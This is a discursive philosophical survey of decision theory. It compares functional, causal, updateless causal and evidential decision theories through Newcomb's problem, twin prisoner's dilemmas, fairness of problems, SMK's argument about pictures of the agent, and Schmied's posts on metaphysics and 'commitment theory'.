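In an earlier experiment, reported in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners instead settled on the acts with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, which the paper contrasts with CDT's approach. How the designer programs the predictor could produce this difference. If the predictor foresees every act, including exploratory ones, the box is full whenever the learner one-boxes, so the learner will estimate a higher value for one-boxing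 than for two-boxing.

Evolution and learning can thus favour opposite behaviour in the same dilemma. Topper's program compares the total winnings of agents whose types are fixed, and one-boxers multiply. A value-based learner compares acts while its policy stays nearly the same, and can end up taking both boxes. Neither result shows which theory an agent should follow, because choosing the procedure already settles whether policies or acts are compared.

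More recent work compares policies in other ways. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) estimates how well an agent reflects on itself from its average performance across many environments that can simulate it and respond to what it would do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests an agent that plans for the least favourable of a range of probability distributions, using simple repeated choices and problems like Newcomb's. These two kinds of test could rank the same agents differently, because the agent with the best average may not have the best worst case.

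### Riches and fairness

Even if a designer makes all these choices and FDT agents finish richer, causal decision theorists can still reply that the contest rewarded irrationality. They can say that the CDT agent did the best she could with the boxes she faced, and was unlucky to face worse boxes than the FDT agents did.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a dilemma can reward a bad theory. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor who gave money only to people who followed this rule would make them rich without making the rule any better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because she fills the opaque box for people who will take only that box, whatever their reasons, and anyone can qualify by predictably doing so. They add that critics can't assume one-boxing is irrational,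 because that is the point in dispute.

They therefore limit their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does or would do in the dilemma at hand. They say that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT in every fair problem they have been able to construct. A problem is unfair by this standard if a mind reader pays people for following EDT, or pays them in one dilemma for what they would do in another.

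Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the idea of a fair problem is hard to make precise. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The rule applies to everybody and depends only on acts, but an FDT agent is always punished, while agents who follow other theories may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a matching game that uses a copy of the CDT agent, but they don't know how to construct the matching game in general.

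Procreation and the story of Alice and Fred also have this structure. In Procreation, the father is the copy, and the matching game gives an updateless CDT agent an updateless CDT father, which removes her advantage. In the other story, Alice would have to study updateless CDT before paying a Fred who follows it. Even then, what she pays him would depend on his policy only if that policy came from what she studied. The comparison may therefore depend on where Fred's policy came from, which the fairness rule was supposed to make irrelevant.

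Schwarz objects that the definition also leaves open what "depends on" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means subjunctive dependence as causal decision theorists understand it, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't change. He argues that FDT agents do best in many of the fair problems only if "depends on" is given a meaning tailored to FDT, and that even then they don't do best in all of them.

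The same difficulty applies to the independent twins, where the two agents agree about the money but not about whether the round was a fair test. An FDT agent holds that her winnings depend only on her function's output, so the dilemma is fair. An updateless CDT agent holds that her winnings depend on both her own policy and her twin's, which she can't affect, so she can attribute her $1,000 to being paired with a defector. The FDT agent will answer that the updateless CDT agent was paired with a defector because she is a defector herself.

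Schwarz allows that selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes if they followed FDT, and that it makes sense to ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent. But the engineer's answer depends on the environment, which might include someone who punishes FDT agents. The engineer can also change what the agent wants. An agent who follows CDT but cares about others will cooperate with her twin, and a vengeful one will refuse blackmail. Schwarz prefers to test theories across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He says selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents on that test, though he admits that he can't prove it is the right test.

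### What the average is an average of

Caspar Oesterheld, one of Bell's co-authors, argues in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no neutral measure of how well such theories perform. A theory that recommends the act with the highest expected value also specifies how to calculate that value, so no other theory can score higher by that calculation. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing scores higher by EDT's calculation and two-boxing scores higher by CDT's.

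Counting money in a simulation may not avoid this problem. Everyone can agree on how much each agent has at the end, but the designer compares averages, which depend on how the designer distributes the agents. For example, a simulation might fill pairs of machines with programs that either cooperate or defect, using the payoffs of the twin dilemma. If the designer tosses a separate coin for each machine, half of all opponents cooperate whatever program an agent runs, so cooperators average $500,000 and defectors $501,000. The designer could instead toss one coin for each pair and give both machines the same program, as in the experiment with randomly chosen source files.

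| How the designer assigns programs | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss for each machine | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| One coin toss for each pair | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Both versions use the same payoffs and programs. Tossing a coin for each machine measures the effect of changing one machine while leaving the other alone, which is what an updateless CDT agent considers when her twin has a separate origin. Tossing one coin for each pair measures the effect of changing both machines together, which is what an FDT agent considers. A contest between theories is like the second version, because the designer who enters an FDT agent in a twin round also gives her an FDT twin.

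A defender of FDT can object that separate tosses often produce two machines that behave differently, whereas the dilemma is about twins. If a single toss sets both machines at once, an updateless CDT agent can object that neither twin can do that.

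## Whether theories with different pictures of the agent can be compared, and how

Tossing one coin for a pair of machines fits the FDT agent's view of what a twin can change, while tossing a coin for each machine fits the updateless CDT agent's view. SMK argues more generally, in a September 2022 post, that theories that disagree about what an agent is have no common measure, and that comparing their results can't show which is better. SMK is objecting to how Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT, by comparing the winnings of several theories in the same dilemmas.

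### The argument from different problems

SMK's argument has these steps:

1. Every decision problem includes at least one agent.
2. CDT takes an agent to be a physical object, and FDT takes an agent to be an algorithm.
3. So CDT and FDT are solving different problems, even when both start from the same story.
4. A fair comparison would need a statement of the problem that is neutral about what an agent is, and we have none.
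5. So the winnings of CDT and FDT agents have no common measure.

"Decision problem" can mean either a story, which must mention someone who decides, or the calculation an agent makes from that story. An engineer could build the twin dilemma out of two computers and a payment system without being told what an agent is. The theories differ in the calculation. A CDT agent considers four outcomes, while an FDT agent considers only the two in which the twins match.

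Theories that calculate differently may still be comparable. Suppose one navigator plots a voyage on a flat chart and another plots it on a globe. They work out different distances, but they sail the same sea, and a harbour master can see who arrives first. SMK needs a further reason why winnings in the twin dilemma can't be compared as arrival times can.

It is also doubtful that FDT and CDT mean entirely different things by "agent". SMK says that for an FDT agent, "you" are also the person in the other room, at least for the purposes of decision theory. Yet when Yudkowsky and Soares calculate what cooperation is worth to an FDT agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma, they count only her own $1,000,000, not the twins' combined $2,000,000. So both theories evaluate her choice by the payoff to the same person. They disagree about how much her choice determines, which is a narrower difference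 than the argument implies.

The argument may also prove too much. *You're Not One "You"*, a post that treats a person at different moments as several agents, describes a counterfactual mugging in which the agent wins $2 on heads if she would pay $1 on tails. The post divides her part among three people. Alice, who cares equally about Bob and Clare, accepts the bet. Bob collects the prize on heads, and Clare is asked to pay on tails. Clare cares only about herself, so she refuses, and nobody would call her irrational. The post suggests that someone who has just seen tails may have the same relation to her earlier self as Clare has to Alice.

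On this view, updating and updateless agents also disagree about who the agent is, because the updateless one chooses on behalf of everyone she might have become. CDT and updateless CDT would then be solving different problems too. SMK can't accept that, because SMK thinks updatelessness is the issue on which FDT and CDT should be compared. SMK could answer that a person remains one agent when a coin lands, and that the dispute is only about which of her beliefs to use. That may be right, but SMK would need to argue for treating the moments of one life differently from the copies of one program.

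### Counting the money from outside

An observer outside both rooms can count the money without holding any view about agents. If the twins were designed independently, each FDT agent will have $1,000,000 and each updateless CDT agent will have $1,000. Money therefore seems to be the neutral measure that SMK says is missing.

SMK doesn't dispute the count. But a theory's recommendation depends on what would have happened otherwise, and the observer has no record of acts that nobody performed. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that every comparison of decision theories depends on a question about what would have happened, and that the choice of question makes a huge difference to the ranking. If we imagine a miracle that overrides one twin's programming at the moment of choice, the other twin is unaffected, as with a separate coin toss for each machine, and defecting looks better. Replacing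 both twins' programs before the game is like a single toss for the pair, and it favours cooperating. The observer's figures are consistent with both answers. DiGiovanni, like Oesterheld, concludes that asking which theory performs best can't by itself settle which one to adopt.

In some problems, the agents' winnings rank the theories more clearly. A commenter on *You're Not One "You"* mentions the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, a relative of counterfactual mugging in which agents who take account of their counterfactual selves do better however the coin lands. Suppose that on either result the predictor asks for $100, and gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid on the other result. Agents who always pay end up with $9,900 on either result and agents who always refuse get nothing, so the ranking is the same whether scoring starts before or after the toss. Even so, a CDT agent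 who sees heads will say that the $10,000 depends on what she would have done on tails, and that refusing now saves her $100.

So SMK's conclusion is too strong if it means that the theories share no measure of what happened, though they do lack a shared measure of what a choice achieved.

The observer can also check the agents' forecasts, but these don't distinguish the two theories, because each agent correctly predicts her own winnings and the game never tests her beliefs about the act she rejects.

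### Genetic decision theory

SMK's other argument is a reduction to absurdity. It uses a hypothetical "genetic decision theory", under which an agent is her genetic material, so a pair of identical twins counts as one agent. In a prisoner's dilemma against her identical twin, a follower of this theory assumes that both will do the same, so she cooperates. If her twin follows it too, they get $1,000,000 each, while a pair of CDT agents would get $1,000 each. Nobody would conclude from this that people are their genes, and SMK infers that the success of FDT agents in the twin dilemma is equally poor evidence that agents are algorithms.

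One commenter objected that the genetic picture is wrong to treat identical twins as making one choice, since anyone who grew up with an identical twin knows that the two sometimes choose differently. Another proposed a dilemma for players with the same genes but different decision theories. The one who follows genetic decision theory cooperates and gets nothing, while her sibling defects and takes $1,001,000. The cooperator had expected $1,000,000, so the outside observer would notice the failed forecast at once.

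SMK agreed, and said the point was that the genetic picture is bad because it predicts badly, which we can find out without looking at anyone's winnings. SMK wants the debate about the algorithmic picture to be about accuracy too, and calls that picture arguably more accurate because it predicts that an agent's twin will choose as she does.

SMK's argument works less well against Yudkowsky and Soares than it first appears. SMK says that we can invent an absurd picture of the agent that gives great results from its own perspective. For example, a follower of genetic decision theory always does well against an identical twin by her own calculation. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents with accurate beliefs do at least as well as others across many fair dilemmas. The follower of genetic decision theory has inaccurate beliefs, and she would lose money to every identical twin who defected.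 Her success in one dilemma is poor evidence for her picture of the agent, but that doesn't show that success across many dilemmas would also be poor evidence.

Accuracy rules out the genetic picture but does not decide between the physicalist and algorithmic ones, because a CDT agent can predict her psychological twin as well as an FDT agent can. SMK relies on this in another reply, to a commenter who had accused CDT of being deluded about whether copies of the agent exist in Newcomb's problem. SMK answered that a CDT agent could recognise that the predictor's head contained a literal copy of her, and disregard the copy because it is causally isolated from her. This means the CDT agent is not inaccurate, but it also removes SMK's reason for calling the algorithmic picture more accurate.

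Genetic decision theory isn't a good stand-in for the algorithmic picture, because genes are physical. SMK suggests reading it as an intervention on the biological part of an agent's predispositions, which affects whatever is downstream. That makes it a version of updateless CDT with a very early intervention. Barnett's rule excludes it, because a genome doesn't faithfully represent an agent's decision procedure if two people with the same genome can follow different theories.

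### Two utilitarians

SMK compares updateless CDT and FDT to two hedonistic utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure and as little pain in the world as possible and disagree only about which beings are conscious. If one thinks that lobsters feel pain and the other doesn't, they will give a cook different advice, but we learn nothing about ethics from their disagreement because it is about lobsters. SMK thinks that updateless CDT and FDT likewise disagree over the twin dilemma because they differ on what an agent is, so we learn nothing from it about how to decide.

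The two utilitarians could settle their disagreement by learning more about lobsters. It is harder to say what an FDT agent and an updateless CDT agent could learn about the twins that would settle theirs, since they already agree about the code, the rooms, the money, and the fact that the two acts will match. A closer comparison might be two utilitarians who agree about exactly what lobsters feel but disagree about whether a lobster's pain counts, which would be an ethical disagreement. SMK's analogy holds only if there is a further fact about how much a choice determines, which philosophical argument could uncover even though observation would not.

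One of SMK's commenters proposed replacing the question of what an agent is with the question of whom she cares about. On that proposal, a prisoner cooperates if she cares about her group and defects if she doesn't. This describes altruists well but not FDT agents, because a selfish FDT agent cooperates to get her own $1,000,000.

SMK considers a more generous reading, on which Yudkowsky and Soares may have some requirements for a good picture of the agent and use the theories' advice to check whether a picture meets them. SMK replies that we could check this directly. If we want agents to regard themselves as determining what their exact copies do, we can see which pictures imply this without working through any dilemmas. Moreover, Yudkowsky and Soares value mutual cooperation for the money it brings, not as a requirement in its own right.

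A defender could answer that people often trust a verdict before they can say what supports it. Someone may be sure that twins should cooperate without knowing whether that is because of what agents are or because of how they should choose. The verdict would then be some evidence for a picture of the agent that implies it. SMK has some sympathy for this answer but thinks we can usually tell which of the two reasons supports a verdict. Cooperation with exact copies plausibly follows from the right picture of the agent, but SMK thinks cooperation with near copies also needs evidential suppositions.

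### Fixing the picture of the agent

SMK recommends choosing one picture of the agent, for reasons independent of the theories' results, and placing every theory in it before comparing them. The main advantage is that each comparison changes only one thing. FDT differs from CDT both in its picture of the agent and in being updateless, so when the two disagree, we can't immediately tell why. Adding updateless CDT and TDT (the updating version of FDT) to the comparison separates the two causes. Within either picture, an agent who becomes updateless leaves the $1,000 in the transparent boxes but treats an independently designed twin as she did before. So FDT's advice about the boxes isn't evidence for the algorithmic picture.

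SMK makes a similar complaint about comparisons between FDT and EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares count the smoking lesion in FDT's favour, because an FDT agent smokes and an EDT agent refrains. But an EDT agent who thinks of herself as an algorithm can reason that she would smoke because her theory recommends it. The people in the statistics smoked for other reasons, so their cancer rates are not evidence about her, and she smokes too. A physicalist who knew how she was reaching her decision could probably reason the same way. Information about her own decision procedure seems to be what helps the EDT agent here, whichever picture of herself she has.

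Fixing one picture of the agent hides the disagreement between FDT and updateless CDT. SMK says that someone who is undecided about the picture should treat the two as the same theory and recognise that their differences have no bearing on decision theory. That advice is reasonable for a philosopher classifying theories, but it doesn't help an agent who is about to play against an independently designed twin, because she has to press one of two buttons and her picture of the agent determines which.

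She could try to choose the more accurate picture first. SMK claims that some pictures really are better than others and gives an example argument for each side. In favour of the algorithmic picture, agency may appear only at a high level of description, in which case a physical description is too detailed to capture it and an algorithmic one leaves out the right details. In favour of the physicalist picture, moving from physics to logic may bring in too many hard problems, such as how to be uncertain about mathematics. This second argument is about convenience, though, and doesn't show that the physicalist picture is more accurate.

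Observation can show whether a stranger's program computes the same function as the agent's, at least on the cases someone tries, but it can't easily show whether the agent controls what the stranger does. A commenter on SMK's post suggested that agents learn where their control ends by testing it, as a mafia boss learns that his orders move the whole group and an ordinary member learns that his don't. If twins test their control by each letting a separate coin decide, their acts will match only about half the time over many rounds. This doesn't prove that neither controls the other, because the coins that now decide are independent, so the two are no longer twins in the relevant sense. If they instead use the same random-number program with the same starting value, their acts will match every time, as both pictures predict.

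### Treating the diagram as a tool

An agent could also use FDT's diagram without believing anything about what she is. According to Elias Schmied's post *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (20 July 2026), this is the official position of the FDT paper, whose conclusion claims that the theory works without any metaphysics. The post attacks that position. Schmied had proposed a different way to avoid the metaphysics in a post of 8 July, and *Decision theory and metaphysics* presents the two posts as parts of one argument.

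Several of Schmied's commenters defended the tool view. One compared FDT to probability theory, where people can say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads without believing in a branch of reality where it does. In the same way, the commenter argued, an FDT agent can consider a world where nobody blackmailed her without believing that it exists. Schmied answered that probabilities may be very slightly metaphysical too, but that an agent who considers whether her own situation is impossible goes much further.

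Defenders also repeat the point that a CDT agent in a deterministic world considers acts that can't happen. Schmied thinks the cases differ because a CDT agent imagines worlds that she could make actual by choosing the act. An FDT agent who has already received a blackmail demand imagines that her refusal prevents the demand from ever arriving, and no choice of hers can make that consistent with what she sees.

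The disagreement is sharpest over the agent's own experience. Some defenders of FDT say that a predictor who models a simple decision function runs that function, so the part of the agent that decides may be in the predictor's head. Schmied replies that a person who has received a demand also has sensory experiences, which the predictor's model lacks. To reach FDT's answer, she would have to give no weight to the fact that she is having these experiences, since even a little weight would make her more willing to pay. Schmied thinks this amounts to rejecting Descartes's claim that a thinker can't doubt her own existence. A commenter replies that an FDT agent can be entirely confident that she is having the experience and still choose by a calculation that leaves that confidence out.

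That reply is coherent, and it describes updateless CDT equally well. But it doesn't explain why anyone should choose by such a calculation. Another commenter suggested that an act is good because it is part of the strategy that wins most. Schmied asked in what sense refusing wins for an AI that someone blackmails as soon as it is switched on, since refusing will only make things worse for that AI. The commenter answered that refusing has the best results according to the AI's model of the world and its way of working out what would happen under a different strategy. A CDT agent could say the same of paying, given her own way of working out what would happen.

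A commenter also tried to show that ordinary game theory already contains the puzzle. Good poker strategy sometimes requires a player to choose at random between folding and raising. The commenter argued that even in a single game against an alien she will never meet again, a game theorist would tell the player to fold if the dice came up that way, and nobody would ask about metaphysics. Schmied thought that anyone who gave this advice would be misled by familiarity with repeated games. A more basic flaw in the comparison is that when both players follow equilibrium strategies, a player randomises only between acts with the same expected value. Folding therefore leaves her no worse off on average, whereas refusing an actual blackmailer does leave the agent worse off.

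The tool view therefore has the same problem as comparisons by winnings. We judge a tool by how well it does its job, and the two sides disagree about what doing this job well means. FDT's tool is also unfinished. In *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, jackmastermind says that a big challenge for FDT is that the agent has to model worlds that contradict logic. Even an agent who claims no view about such worlds needs a rule for what happens in them. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* is more hopeful and says that one can build well-defined variants of FDT that achieve what the original attempted.

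### Stating the metaphysics openly

Schmied wants defenders of FDT to say what they believe about reality. He complains that commenters on a recent critique of FDT by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued about the words "rational" and "decision theory", and about whether FDT agents get more utility, but hardly anyone mentioned metaphysics. Schmied can imagine a better version of the FDT paper that starts from computationalism, the view that a mind is a computation, and shows that decision theory then leads to strange consequences, such as seeming to change the past.

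Openness would at least show critics what they have to deny. Schmied quotes Soares as saying that "you're flat-out metaphysically wrong" would be a valid objection to his position, but that the complaint that he turns down guaranteed payoffs would not. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies to an agent who is certain of her situation. Someone who thinks she may be an abstract computation, or that her decision affects whether her situation is real, can deny that she has this certainty.

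Different metaphysical views can also lead to different advice, which is a reason to state them. Suppose an agent in counterfactual mugging pays after tails because she believes in another branch of reality where the coin landed heads. If she learns that physical laws had fixed the toss in advance and that no such branch exists, she loses her reason to pay. An agent who evaluates policies by her prior still has a reason to pay. Dai raised a harder case in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. An updateless agent can make sense of her attitude to physical possibilities by supposing that all possible worlds exist. If she is also updateless about mathematics, she would seem to need impossible worlds to exist, which Dai thinks makes no sense.

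The demand for metaphysics, however, mostly doesn't help us choose between FDT and updateless CDT. Schmied says that FDT departs from a normal view of the world only when an agent has had no time to commit herself in advance. Updateless CDT agents also refuse blackmail in that situation, so updateless CDT needs the same explanation. The two theories still differ when the agent has time to prepare, because a CDT agent sees no point in committing herself to cooperate with an independently designed twin. Schmied treats that kind of case as part of the older dispute between causal and evidential suppositions, and regards updatelessness as the more important proposal.

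Some commenters disliked the label more than the demand. One argued that calling a claim metaphysical can be a way of studying it politely without asking whether it is true. Schmied answered that the post was sympathetic to the strange claims and was meant to get people to discuss them.

### Commitment in place of decision

The earlier post, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, offers a way to keep most of FDT's advice without its metaphysics. Both sides accept that, before a blackmailer examines her, an agent would do well to bind herself not to pay. She can't foresee every such situation, so Schmied proposes one general commitment, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would then be the study of which acts are rational, and commitment theory the study of how people should force their future selves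 to be irrational.

A traveller who has made this commitment pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. She need not think that paying is rational or that it changes the past, because she has become someone who keeps to such plans. Schmied applies the same reasoning to a milder version of Bomb, where the box without the bomb sprays glitter over the agent's living room, which takes hours to clean up. The agent weeps and reaches for the glitter, but finds that she can't betray her past self, so she takes the box with the bomb and burns. Schmied calls it an empirical question whether a person could go that far, and notes that people do get up early because they told themselves to the night before. Two readers replied that they would abandon their past selves at that point.

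The proposal gives causal decision theorists something they can accept. In a comment, the decision theorist Kenny Easwaran said that CDT and FDT are both right but answer different questions. CDT is about which act is rational, and FDT is about which decision algorithm is rational. He thinks Newcomb's problem shows that the best algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act, and he compared this to the conflict between judging each act by its consequences and judging the rules that people follow. Schmied disagreed, because defenders of FDT claim that the act FDT recommends is itself correct, and Schmied thinks they are right. Schmied offers commitment theory as a way to start a conversation but doesn't hold it.

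In the LessWrong discussion of *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Dai doubted that the reframing was a good place to start. He objected to giving up the word "rational" before anyone had ruled out a more elegant account on which agents should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. Dai worried that such a compromise could win more readers now but cause more confusion later.

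A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, presumably Yudkowsky, made the more technical objection that a CDT agent who makes the general commitment becomes Son of CDT, which is not an FDT agent and loses to anyone who committed earlier. Schmied answered that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted them precisely enough to tell whether they would follow FDT or make the commitment. This answer is plausible for people but less so for a program, since someone may have kept an old copy of its code.

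Schmied calls the general commitment tautologically good, but it is unclear what it requires when other people can commit too. One reader asked whether they had just committed to holding out for $9 in an ultimatum game, where two players get $10 only if they agree on how to divide it. That would have been a good commitment against someone who had made none, but if both players have made it, neither gets anything.

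The same gap appears in the twin dilemma. The value of having committed to cooperate with an independently designed twin depends on what else would have changed. An updateless CDT agent calculates that the commitment loses $1,000, and an FDT agent calculates that it gains $999,000. Schmied concedes in a footnote that commitment theory needs the right suppositions for dealing with similar agents, but treats that as a separate issue. A commenter thought it might be the more important issue, since evidential agents could find reasons to cooperate with distant civilisations they will never contact and causal agents would not. Schmied replied that a CDT agent would cooperate too if she used logical suppositions. But such an agent already reasons about her twin as an FDT agent does, and a CDT agent who makes the general commitment has been given no reason to reason that way.
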